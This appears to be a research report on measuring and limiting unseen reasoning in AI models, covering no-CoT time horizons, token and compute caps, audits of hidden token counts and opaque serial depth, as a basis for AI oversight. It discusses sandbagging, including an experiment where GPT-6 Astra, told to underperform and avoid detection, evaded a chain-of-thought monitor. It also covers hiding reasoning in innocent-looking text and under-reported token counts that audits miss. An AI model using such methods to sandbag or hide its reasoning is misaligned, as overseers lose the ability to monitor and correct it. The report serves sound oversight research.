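In METR's tests, an agent works through a task over many steps, writing code, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. A 27-hour horizon describes what the agent achieves by the end, not how much of the reasoning happened between one readable point and the next. Two models could have the same horizon even if one writes down every inference and the other does most of its reasoning inside its forward passes. To learn about a single step, testers have to confine the model to one, for example by making it answer without any chain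 of thought.

A horizon isn't a running time either, since METR's agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's definition of a long task roughly matches the serial reasoning that an overseer would want to limit by keeping steps small. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share them out. The parts of a long task have to depend on one another, as in debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault.

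But a person does the work serially, and a model may do it another way. According to METR, agents often write code in one go that a person would develop by trial and error, and they need to look up less. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, a speculative conversion of playing strength into human thinking time would have given the chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or even days. Those programs searched through far more positions than any person does. Kwa, by contrast, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because of the models' poor visual perception. The human time doesn't measure how much reasoning the machine did in any of these cases.

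Human time is an especially poor guide to difficulty for AI at the lengths people have proposed for a step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, whereas METR's curve assumes a steady rise. Longer tasks were clearly harder over the whole range, but difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

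Ought's ten minutes fall in the middle of this flat stretch. If the pattern holds for other tasks, a developer who tightened a step limit from 20 minutes to five would exclude very little that the model could do before. The flat stretch may partly reflect which tasks METR included, and Nguyen and Fithian allow that some other feature of a task might predict difficulty better than human time does. Either way, the flat stretch is a validity gap in the range where a developer would most likely set a step limit.

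### Reproducing a task's human time

Outsiders can check METR's calculations because METR publishes its analysis code and data. Nguyen and Fithian used these to refit the curves, as did ErnestScribbler. Checking the human times is harder, because a second party would have to give the same tasks to new people, and METR has published only 34 of the 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also found that 29% of the human times were estimated by an expert rather than measured.

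METR keeps most tasks private because a model that had seen the answers in training would look more capable than it is. It asks that nobody train on the tasks it does publish, but it can't enforce this. METR could publish old tasks once new ones have replaced them, which would let others check its timing methods without spoiling current results. To check tasks still in use, an outside auditor would have to negotiate terms for private access.

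Besides the tasks, a second party would need a record of each attempt, including the failures, with the person's experience, pay and reason for stopping. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on whether more skilled people were given the harder tasks. If they were, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and even the doubling time could be wrong.

Barry estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. On his figures, one person's time on a ten-minute task would usually be between four and 27 minutes. Averaging four successful attempts narrows the range to between six and 16 minutes, and getting within 25% of the true length takes about 20 attempts. These figures assume that the people doing the repeat timings resemble those who did the original ones. Twenty maintainers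 would have similar times to one another, but their times would still be far from those of METR's contractors.

Human times for long tasks are prohibitively expensive to measure. Timing just two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Twenty successful attempts at a ten-minute task would take less than three and a half hours in total. A second party could therefore afford to check human times for single steps, but at that scale the times are least informative about how hard a task is for a model.

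## Human completion time for answers without written reasoning

METR's time horizon covers whole tasks. The equivalent for a single unseen step is the no-CoT time horizon. It is the time humans take to complete questions that a model gets right half the time when it has to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Of the measures based on human time, it comes closest to measuring the size of a bounded step in human minutes.

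### Making a model answer at once

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended Ryan Greenblatt's research by testing 14 leading models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They used 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and subjects closer to safety, such as hiding a message in ordinary text. They wrote prompts for each benchmark to stop the model from reasoning in writing, and restricted the format of its replies. Their main results come from questions with very short answers, so the model runs only a few forward passes after reading the question.

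Written reasoning is harder to prevent in longer answers, because a model that has to write a program can reason inside the program. Some models put long comments between the lines of code, or add code that does nothing useful. The instructions for one coding benchmark therefore banned comments, as well as planning inside print statements or text strings.

Ward and colleagues define human time as the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper, but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of measured times and had it estimate the missing ones. They then fitted the same kind of curve as METR did.

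### About three minutes

GPT-5.5 has a no-CoT horizon of about three minutes, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Ward and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. Until GPT-4, horizons with and without written reasoning grew at a similar rate. Since then, METR's horizons, which include written reasoning, have grown about twice as fast. The researchers attribute this to reasoning in text, which they say accounts for most of the recent gains. This helps anyone who relies on reading that text, though unwritten reasoning has also been growing.

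The trend held up after dropping any one model or looking at each subject separately, with doubling times between 246 and 387 days. It also roughly held up using only questions with measured human times, which gave an estimate of 349 days, but the interval stretched from 166 to 1,883 days. The measured times alone are therefore compatible with both very fast and very slow growth, and much of the apparent precision comes from times that a model estimated.

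Another weakness, pointed out by a critic in an online discussion, is that only one kind of task in the main set of short-answer questions takes people more than half an hour, namely checking the record of an AI agent's work for sabotage. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks of under a minute and on these very long ones, but badly on tasks of about five minutes. It likely did well on the long ones because people spend much of the time reading the record, while a model processes all of it in parallel. Ought's relay players had the same problem, because their time included reading as well as thinking. The researchers replied that leaving out any one benchmark made little difference to the trend, and that adding longer tasks shortened the doubling time only a little. This supports the trend, but it remains unclear what an hour of human time means for a task that is mostly reading.

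The questions are also becoming too easy for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon*, and tasks that a model nearly always gets right can't show where its success rate falls to 50%. On competition mathematics alone, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At one doubling every 373 days, a rise of that size would have taken about three years. AISI warned that Astra's training might have included some of the problems.

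### Tokens instead of minutes

Ward and colleagues also used a second unit, the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons in text, needs to answer a question. They gave o3-mini each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in any successful attempt, which removes some of the padding and false starts. They dropped questions that o3-mini failed all eight times. A model's reasoning-token horizon is the number of o3-mini tokens at which that model succeeds half the time when answering without written reasoning.

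GPT-5.5's reasoning-token horizon is about 1,500 tokens. This means it has an even chance of answering, without written reasoning, a question for which o3-mini needs to write roughly two or three pages. The doubling time measured in tokens is 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days. This interval is narrower than the one for human time, but the calculation treats the token counts as exact while allowing for errors in the human times.

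At GPT-5.5's two horizons, a minute of human work corresponds to about 500 tokens, but this ratio is not a reliable way to convert between the two. For example, Rohan Subramani wrote a question that asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the namesake of the airport that serves the national capital farthest down the Danube. Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in less than two minutes. A reasoning model that knew them could probably write out the reasoning in about 100 tokens.

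Measured in human time, the question might use up to two-thirds of GPT-5.5's horizon, so a model of that standard should get it right more often than not. Measured in tokens, it uses about a fifteenth of the horizon, so the model should hardly ever fail. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, got it wrong in all 50 attempts. Both units made the question look too easy, and tokens were further off.

The units can also disagree in the other direction. People in the timing trials had a calculator, so they could multiply two large numbers in a few seconds, while a model without one may need to write out the whole calculation. The token unit also can't measure questions that are too hard for o3-mini. This mattered little at first, because the tested models rarely gave immediate answers to questions that o3-mini couldn't solve with reasoning, but a stronger model would answer more of these questions immediately.

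### Remembering an answer

A model may answer quickly because it has memorized all or part of the answer. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test recall, but they included many that need a lot of reasoning and think the overall figure tracks reasoning well. If a person takes ten minutes to prove a small result that the model has seen many times in training, the model's correct answer would count as ten minutes of unseen reasoning even if the model did almost none.

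Such shortcuts can be hard to spot. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it answers correctly without using either her year of birth or the host that year. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions where the name and the answer might have appeared together in the training text.

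Writing new questions is another remedy. Subramani first suspected that Astra's long mathematics horizon came from training on the test problems, but dropped this suspicion when Astra also did well on questions he had just made up. He says it may still have answered some of them without working through every link.

Recall is one of the less dangerous errors for someone setting a safety limit, because it makes the horizon too long and so leads the developer to overestimate how much the model can work out unseen. It would still make comparisons between models unreliable, since a new model could seem to reason better just because it had learned more of the answers.

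### Good at some things, bad at others

GPT-5.5's scores without a chain of thought vary widely across tasks. In the comparison in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon*, it got every arithmetic question right, along with 64% of a set of doctoral-level science questions and 39% of competition mathematics problems. It solved 25% of sudokus but only 3% of KenKen puzzles, which also involve filling a grid with numbers. Astra's scores are higher but no more even. On the individual benchmarks where its time horizon could be measured, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for checking another agent's actions for sabotage.

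A single horizon averages over these skills, so it depends on which ones the testers chose and how many questions they included for each. A limit on unseen reasoning should be based on the skills that would help a model evade its overseers, especially the one it is best at. If a model could recognize a test that a person would need an hour to recognize, failing at KenKen puzzles would not make it safe.

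Models have been especially weak at combining remembered facts. They can often recall two facts separately but fail a question that needs both. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes evidence that a model's upper layers often don't use a fact its lower layers have retrieved. In the Olympics example, a model might correctly retrieve the year of birth but not use it to look up the host. In another experiment, researchers taught models invented facts so that no shortcut in the training text could help. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

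This weakness is somewhat reassuring, since a plan to evade oversight would probably have to combine many facts about the situation. But the weakness is shrinking. For chains that include some fairly obscure facts, Subramani puts GPT-5.6 Sol's limit at two or three steps and Astra's at four or five.

### Scores that are too low

Reasoning models are trained to think at length before they answer, so Ward and colleagues expect them to score lower when they must answer at once. The design of the test can also change the measured horizon of the same model. Better prompts or different questions might raise scores, and adding meaningless text can raise or lower them. When testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. A model can do some extra calculation while it processes such text, but Anthropic, which found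 a limited benefit in Claude Mythos Preview, says this calculation has to be almost entirely parallel. On a set of questions about strategic scheming, adding just ten numbers lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic thinks this is fairly unlikely to have affected its evidence on unseen reasoning, because the tasks are straightforward, such as mathematics problems, and it isn't obvious what would follow from a high or low score. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added that it had trained the model to do well on such tasks. Both arguments are sensible, but the first gets weaker as developers cite no-CoT mathematics scores in public safety reports, which may end up in later models' training data.

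Catching a model that did this would be difficult. OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is inclined to do this on its own. Deliberate errors would be even harder to catch on a test without a chain of thought, because the monitor would have no reasoning to read.

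### Why a safety limit needs an upper bound

Like any test of ability, a no-CoT horizon gives only a lower bound, because a wrong answer shows only that the model failed that question, asked in that way. Ward and colleagues describe the horizon as a lower bound and recommend that companies track it as one. OpenAI says its tests of dangerous capabilities also give only lower bounds, since different prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more capability.

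A limit on step size, by contrast, is a claim about what a model can't do. A developer who says that no step contains more than ten minutes of human reasoning is saying that the model can't do a harder problem in one step, however it is prompted. Testing can show that a system breaks such a limit much more easily than it can show that the system keeps to it. A horizon of 12 minutes would be strong evidence against the developer's claim, apart from doubts about recall and the human times, but a horizon of three minutes wouldn't prove it.

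Developers have nevertheless used low scores as evidence of safety. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably too weak at unseen reasoning to keep working out a complex sabotage plan from scratch without anyone noticing. It cited no-CoT mathematics benchmarks and sabotage tests in which it monitored or turned off the model's reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the broader claim about the model's limits but found significant problems with the argument. METR objected that Anthropic had limited evidence about the model's ability to hide what it was doing and hadn't used strong methods, such as fine-tuning, to bring that ability out.

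If a model still failed after developers trained it on thousands of similar questions with immediate answers, as METR suggests, the failure would be much stronger evidence that the model can't answer without written reasoning, though mainly for questions of that kind. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no broad assessment of which sabotage-related tasks its models could do without extended thinking. A developer could also leave a safety margin, for example by treating a measured human completion time of three minutes as thirty, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

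Ward and colleagues point out that a model could learn to hide reasoning in text that looks innocent. Even a perfect upper bound on immediate answers would therefore leave open the loophole that coded messages create for timed helpers.

How much this matters depends on how much reasoning a harmful act takes. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough to work out a long-term plan to gain power. They projected that the time would rise to about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030, when they expected evasion to be much easier. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging takes no more than three steps of reasoning. If so, even the lower bound is enough for some of the behaviour that small steps were meant to prevent.

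### What an outsider can run

Anyone with an account on a commercial model can do much of this work by sending it questions, asking for one-word answers and counting how many are correct. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on two models, for 540 answers per model. Ward and colleagues say their tests need little computing power. Like METR, they keep their questions private, but they will share them on request.

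Outsiders can't see whether the model answered without reasoning first, because commercial providers often hide the chain of thought and report only how many reasoning tokens the model used. Subramani relied on OpenAI's interface reporting zero reasoning tokens for every answer, as did the testers who added strings of numbers to Astra's questions. He also had some indirect evidence, because Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it had used a long hidden chain of thought. Timing the replies might provide another clue, but speed also depends on the provider's hardware and load. The token unit also depends on OpenAI, because the company supplies the token counts for o3-mini. If OpenAI withdrew that model, outsiders couldn't measure new questions on the same scale.

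Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid most of these problems. A tester who runs the model can see every token it produces and can fine-tune it as much as the budget allows. The research behind the three-minute figure covered 35 such models as well as the commercial ones.

Only the developer of a commercial model can search its full training data for the test questions. The developer also decides how much fine-tuning outsiders may do and which results to publish. Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos Preview's mathematics horizon was much higher with a chain of thought than without one, but redacted some of the accompanying material to protect intellectual property. Readers of the public report have to take the comparison on trust. One alternative is to show an outside reviewer the full report. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic provided the unredacted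 text and answered more than two dozen questions about it.

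## Token and compute limits when the reasoning is hidden

A cap on tokens is the easiest step limit to enforce, because software can count tokens as the model produces them and stop at any number. The cap is less useful when outsiders can't read the tokens. Customers of commercial reasoning models pay for the whole chain of thought but usually see only a summary of it, or nothing, so for them the whole hidden chain is a single step, however long it is. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one.

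### Hard limits and targets

OpenAI and Anthropic each offer one hard limit, which covers the hidden reasoning and the visible answer together. OpenAI lets customers cap the total number of tokens in a response, and a model that reaches the cap stops even if it hasn't finished. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the company's equivalent cap applies to each request, and customers can't set a separate budget for thinking. An agent that makes twenty requests can therefore use up to twenty times the cap.

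The settings that control the reasoning itself are only targets. OpenAI's effort setting "guides" the model on how much to think, and the model still spends fewer tokens on simple questions. Anthropic's *Effort* describes its setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For whole agent tasks, Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token total with a running countdown that the model can use to pace itself, though it may overrun to finish something it has started. Google lets users of its Gemini 2.5 models request a specific number of thinking tokens but warns that a model might use more or fewer. Its Gemini 3 models have levels instead, and even "minimal" doesn't guarantee that thinking is off.

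| Setting | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: maximum output tokens | reasoning and answer in one response | hard limit |
| OpenAI: reasoning effort | how much the model thinks | target |
| Anthropic: maximum tokens | thinking and answer in one request | hard limit |
| Anthropic: effort | thinking, answer and tool requests | target |
| Anthropic: task budget | a whole agent task | target |
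| Google: thinking budget | thinking tokens | target |
| Google: thinking level | how much the model thinks | target |

None of these puts a hard limit on reasoning alone. Suppose the owner of the small firm caps the contract summary at 3,600 tokens, expecting 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 600 of summary. The model could use 3,500 tokens on reasoning and run out after a few sentences of summary, or use all 3,600 on reasoning and write no summary. OpenAI warns that customers may pay for a response with no visible text, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. A tight cap can therefore leave a step with nothing to read, which defeats the purpose of a design built from readable steps.

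Customers can't always switch reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a reasoning effort setting of "none", and Claude Fable 5.2 always determines for itself whether to reason. This makes a no-CoT time horizon harder to measure for these models.

### Equal compute, unequal length

A limit on computing power corrects one weakness of a token cap, which is that a token from a large model takes much more arithmetic than a token from a small one. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and those are the active ones.) If *N* is the number of active parameters and *T* the number of tokens, the compute is about

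$$C \approx 2NT$$

This leaves out attention, the part of the network that uses information from earlier text. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer.

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. One chain of 32,000 tokens therefore takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, the same as sixteen parallel chains of 2,000 tokens, but it is sixteen times as long as each of them. A plan that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning, each part building on the last, could fit in the long chain but not in any of the short ones. The last row of the table shows the same compute used by a model a tenth of the size.

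| Active parameters | Chains | Tokens per chain | Operations | Forward passes in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 | 32,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 32,000 |
| 100 billion | 16 | 2,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 320,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 320,000 |

So one compute limit allows sequences that differ in length by a factor of 160. Attention would narrow this range somewhat, because the longest chain would use more compute than the others. The total on a bill doesn't show how long the sequence was. OpenAI's "pro" mode, for example, adds up all the work behind an answer and charges for the tokens as one amount, so a customer billed for 32,000 tokens can't tell from that number how many of them followed one another.

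Total compute also includes reading as well as reasoning. If the forty-page contract comes to 25,000 tokens, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations to read it and 0.72 × 10¹⁵ to write 3,600 tokens. Doubling the hidden reasoning from 3,000 tokens to 6,000 would raise the total by about 10%. A developer who had left a little slack in the compute limit for longer contracts would probably not notice the increase.

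### What a token count misses

Tokens carry very different amounts of reasoning. A phrase like "let me check that again" takes several tokens and settles nothing, while a single token can record the result of a hard inference. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports token counts for mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty, and some models wrote less as the problems got harder. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on its failed attempts at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest, perhaps because it abandoned each approach sooner. Across all attempts at the easiest level, it averaged about three times as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

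The same text can even have different token counts for different models. One model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, might treat "subcontractor" as one token, while another's treats it as three. A developer could lower the count for every chain of thought, without changing the reasoning, by switching to a tokenizer with longer tokens. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the count can vary even with a single tokenizer, because different sequences of tokens can spell out the same text. Counting characters, as Ought did, avoids this problem but none of the others.

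Training can also teach a model to do in one forward pass what used to take several written steps. Suppose a model solves a problem in twelve written steps of 20 tokens each, and its successor writes down only every third result. The token count falls from 240 to 80, but the amount of reasoning is the same and more of it is hidden. Recent models have moved in this direction. Subramani estimates that GPT-6 Astra can link more facts without writing anything down than GPT-5.6 Sol could.

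Filler tokens, which add no information, cause a different gap. Examples are a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 500 that testers attached to Astra's questions. Each filler token gives the model another position at which to calculate, so the model could, for example, check many combinations at once when searching a long list for three numbers that add up to zero. But unlike a meaningful token, a filler token carries no result back to the bottom layer for further work, so the longest sequence of dependent operations hardly grows.

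Filler tokens can still help a little with serial problems, because doing side calculations in parallel may free some layers for the main line of reasoning. But 500 tokens of dots count the same under a token cap as 500 tokens of argument, even though they are very different steps. When the provider hides the tokens, the customer can't tell which kind the model produced.

### Tokens and human effort

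Despite these gaps, token counts rise and fall with human effort on some tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave six sets of reasoning problems to GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI. For each problem, they compared the number of reasoning tokens with the average time people had taken. The correlation within each set ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Across the six sets, the correlation between average token count and average human time was about 0.89, though six points are very few.

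Arithmetic gave the most detailed evidence. Problems are harder for people when they involve subtraction instead of addition, carrying, a third number or two-digit numbers. Hu and Wang found that the models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying clearly slowed people down when the problems were shown in digits but not when they were shown in words, and the larger model had the same pattern. Such a close match is unlikely if reasoning models simply pad their answers out of habit, as critics had suggested because the models can write at length even about 2 + 2.

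On arithmetic, the models in the study used almost the same number of tokens at the low effort setting as at the high one, and on most of the other problem sets the difference was small. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit and that training determines how much a model writes about each kind of problem. Lowering the effort setting to make reasoning steps smaller might therefore change very little on models like those in the study, though larger commercial models may respond more.

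A high correlation also doesn't show how much human time a given number of tokens represents. If a model wrote twice as much about every problem, the correlation would stay the same even though every step had doubled in length. The relationship depends on training too. Hu and Wang describe earlier work on distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to copy a stronger one's written reasoning. The smaller models still wrote long chains of thought, but their average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

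Results for other tasks are mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning tokens tracked human response times on problems that ask for the likeliest explanation of some facts. This held after controlling for question length, which had a correlation of 0.67 with human time, presumably because longer questions take longer to read. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built on invented words and found no general match between tokens and human effort. To translate minutes into tokens, a developer would have to measure the relationship separately for each model and each kind of task.

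### Auditing a hidden count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report the number of hidden reasoning tokens with each response. Customers normally have to trust that number, and since they pay by the token, researchers have mostly worried about providers that report too many. CoIn is a method for checking the count without showing the customer the reasoning, but it needs an auditor that both sides trust.

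The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It then runs each token and each block through an embedding model, a small network that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The auditor chooses this network so the provider can't tamper with it. A token's list and its block's list together form the token's fingerprint.

The provider converts each fingerprint into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the fingerprint changes at all. It combines these codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one code remains. For 3,000 tokens, which the method pads to 4,096 places, this takes 12 rounds. The provider gives the final code to the auditor, which commits the provider to one set of tokens. To show that a token belongs to the set, the provider must supply that token's fingerprint and 12 other codes, from which the auditor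 can recompute the final one.

A customer who doubts the bill starts by choosing about 30% of the blocks at random, and the auditor requests fingerprints for a tenth of the tokens in each. If the recomputed code doesn't match, the provider has changed something since the commitment. Because the provider could also have padded the reasoning before the commitment, two small networks score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the answer. If the scores are too low, the customer draws more blocks. If the check never passes, the auditor flags the bill, and the customer can ask to see the reasoning.

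Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1. When there were three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, the better version detected up to 94.7% of cases on average. When 10% of the tokens were fabricated, CoIn detected 40.1%. The two scoring networks, tested separately, wrongly flagged about 12% and 17% of honest samples, partly because real reasoning includes passages that contribute nothing to the answer. The provider had to reveal fewer than 40% of the block embeddings and fewer than 4% of the tokens.

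CoIn depends on the provider's cooperation and on evidence the provider prepares. Hoque and colleagues found that audits of this kind can pass even when the model never generated the tokens. They recommend evidence outside the provider's control, such as reports from secure hardware, cryptographic proofs, or a rerun by a third party.

Step limits have a further problem, because a provider that breaks one would want to report too few tokens. If a model writes 20,000 tokens and the provider commits to only 3,000 of them, every fingerprint would match and every block would be relevant, so CoIn would not detect the missing 17,000. Pricing gives some protection, since the provider would lose the revenue from those tokens, but a developer that uses its own model internally has no such revenue to lose.

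*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating how long the hidden reasoning should have been. An estimate could in principle expose a token count that is too low or too high, but it can only be rough because the same answer can follow a short or a long chain of thought. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) introduces a test for excess tokens that customers can run using responses alone, and it found behaviour consistent with deliberately inflated output in 7 of 15 commercial services.

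### Replaying the output

An outsider can learn little from a token count without knowing which model produced the tokens. Providers can save money by quietly serving a smaller or cheaper version of the advertised model. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave outputs inconsistent with the weights Meta released.

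An auditor can check a provider's output by running the same model on the same input and comparing the results. The outputs often differ even when the provider is honest, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most likely token. The paper's method allows for such differences.

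At each position, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole random sequence, so a verifier who has the seed can reproduce it. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished output into a trusted copy of the model. Because the copy can process the whole text at once, this is several times faster than generating it. The verifier then adds the same noise and sees which token the copy would have picked at each position. If *v* is the verifier's token and *c* the provider's, the difference at that position is

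$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

Here *ℓ* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the noise, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

In the contract example, the text has reached "either party may terminate on ninety". Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.3 for "days", 5.1 for "calendar" and 1.3 for "pages". Then *δ* is zero if the provider's next token is "days", 0.2 if it is "calendar" and 4 if it is "pages". Rounding could explain a difference of 0.2 but hardly one of 4. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on several kinds of hardware. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly.

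Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a model with weights compressed to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. With 300 tokens of output, it separated the compressed model from the real one with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Compressing the model's stored record of earlier text was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model running on mixed hardware, the standard version of the method couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0.

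For this check, the provider has to hand over the prompt, the output tokens, the seed and the settings, and the verifier needs the model's weights. An earlier method, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), needs no seed. The provider saves a fingerprint of the largest values in the model's final layer, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 580 kilobytes for the 72,000-token contract job. In tests on three fairly small open models, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues object that TOPLOC shows only that the fingerprints fit the text, not that the model generated the text.

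*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check the work of untrusted computers that helped train a reasoning model. Verification ran up to 100 times faster than generation. The computers' operators didn't know which batches would be checked, so they risked getting caught if they cheated on any of them.

Replay could also help check a token limit, if the verifier received the hidden reasoning along with the answer. Each token of the answer depends on everything before it, so if a provider left out most of the chain of thought, the verifier's copy of the model would probably pick different tokens in many places. The check would work better for a 600-token summary than for a one-word answer that the model might have given without the omitted reasoning.

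### When the weights are secret too

Customers of closed models have neither the weights nor the hidden text. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, found only one check on providers that a customer can run alone. The customer collects samples from the service and tests statistically whether they differ from samples produced with the official weights. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes. Without the official weights, a customer can only compare a service's current output with its past output. Neither comparison can verify a token count.

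Cryptography might offer a way around this, because a zero-knowledge proof can convince anyone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that one earlier system would have taken 18 days to prove a 2,000-token response from a model with 13 billion parameters.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the computation. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and settings, then attaches a proof to each response. The proof covers the hidden chain of thought, the visible answer and the usage figures that the provider reports. Song produced a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model in 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and an ordinary computer could check a proof in about 10 milliseconds. Frontier models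 are far larger, so the computation needed to produce proofs for them remains a serious obstacle.

Sampling also allows a provider, at the default settings, to skip just under half the computation, or substitute just under half the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that tolerance from half to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The system is designed to catch providers that replace the whole model with one needing less computation. Such a replacement usually changes far more than half the computation, so the default may be adequate for customers worried about it.

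Song explicitly leaves out the case in which the model chooses to write a shorter chain of thought. The provider would then have run the right model with the right settings and reported the right number of tokens, so the proof would be valid, even if the model had kept its chain short by doing more of the reasoning inside each forward pass.

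## Opaque serial depth: counting operations between readable points

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of dependent operations between two readable points. The measure matters because how much reasoning a model can do inside a forward pass depends partly on how many operations it can do in sequence. Anyone who knows a network's design can calculate an upper limit on its opaque serial depth without running the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the measure in March 2026. In September, Redwood Research published a version with firmer rules about which text counts as readable.

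### Why depth measures serial work

The measure comes from the theory of circuits, where a circuit is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers travel along wires into gates, and each gate does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or picking the larger. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any route from an input to an output.

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. A person working down a column does them one after another, which gives a depth of seven. Four people could instead add one pair each at the same time, then two of them could add the four results in pairs, and one could add the last two numbers. That is still seven additions, but the depth is three. Adding *n* numbers this way has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up, so a million numbers have a depth of 20.

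Other calculations seem to offer no such saving. Suppose someone squares a number, divides by a large fixed number, keeps the remainder, and repeats this 1,000 times. For suitable divisors, nobody knows how to finish much sooner with extra helpers, because each round needs the result of the one before. Depth is roughly the time a calculation would take with unlimited helpers, so it measures the serial work in a forward pass and leaves out most of the parallel work.

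Many different circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth by the shallowest:

$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{C}\,\max_{P}\,\text{length}(P)$$

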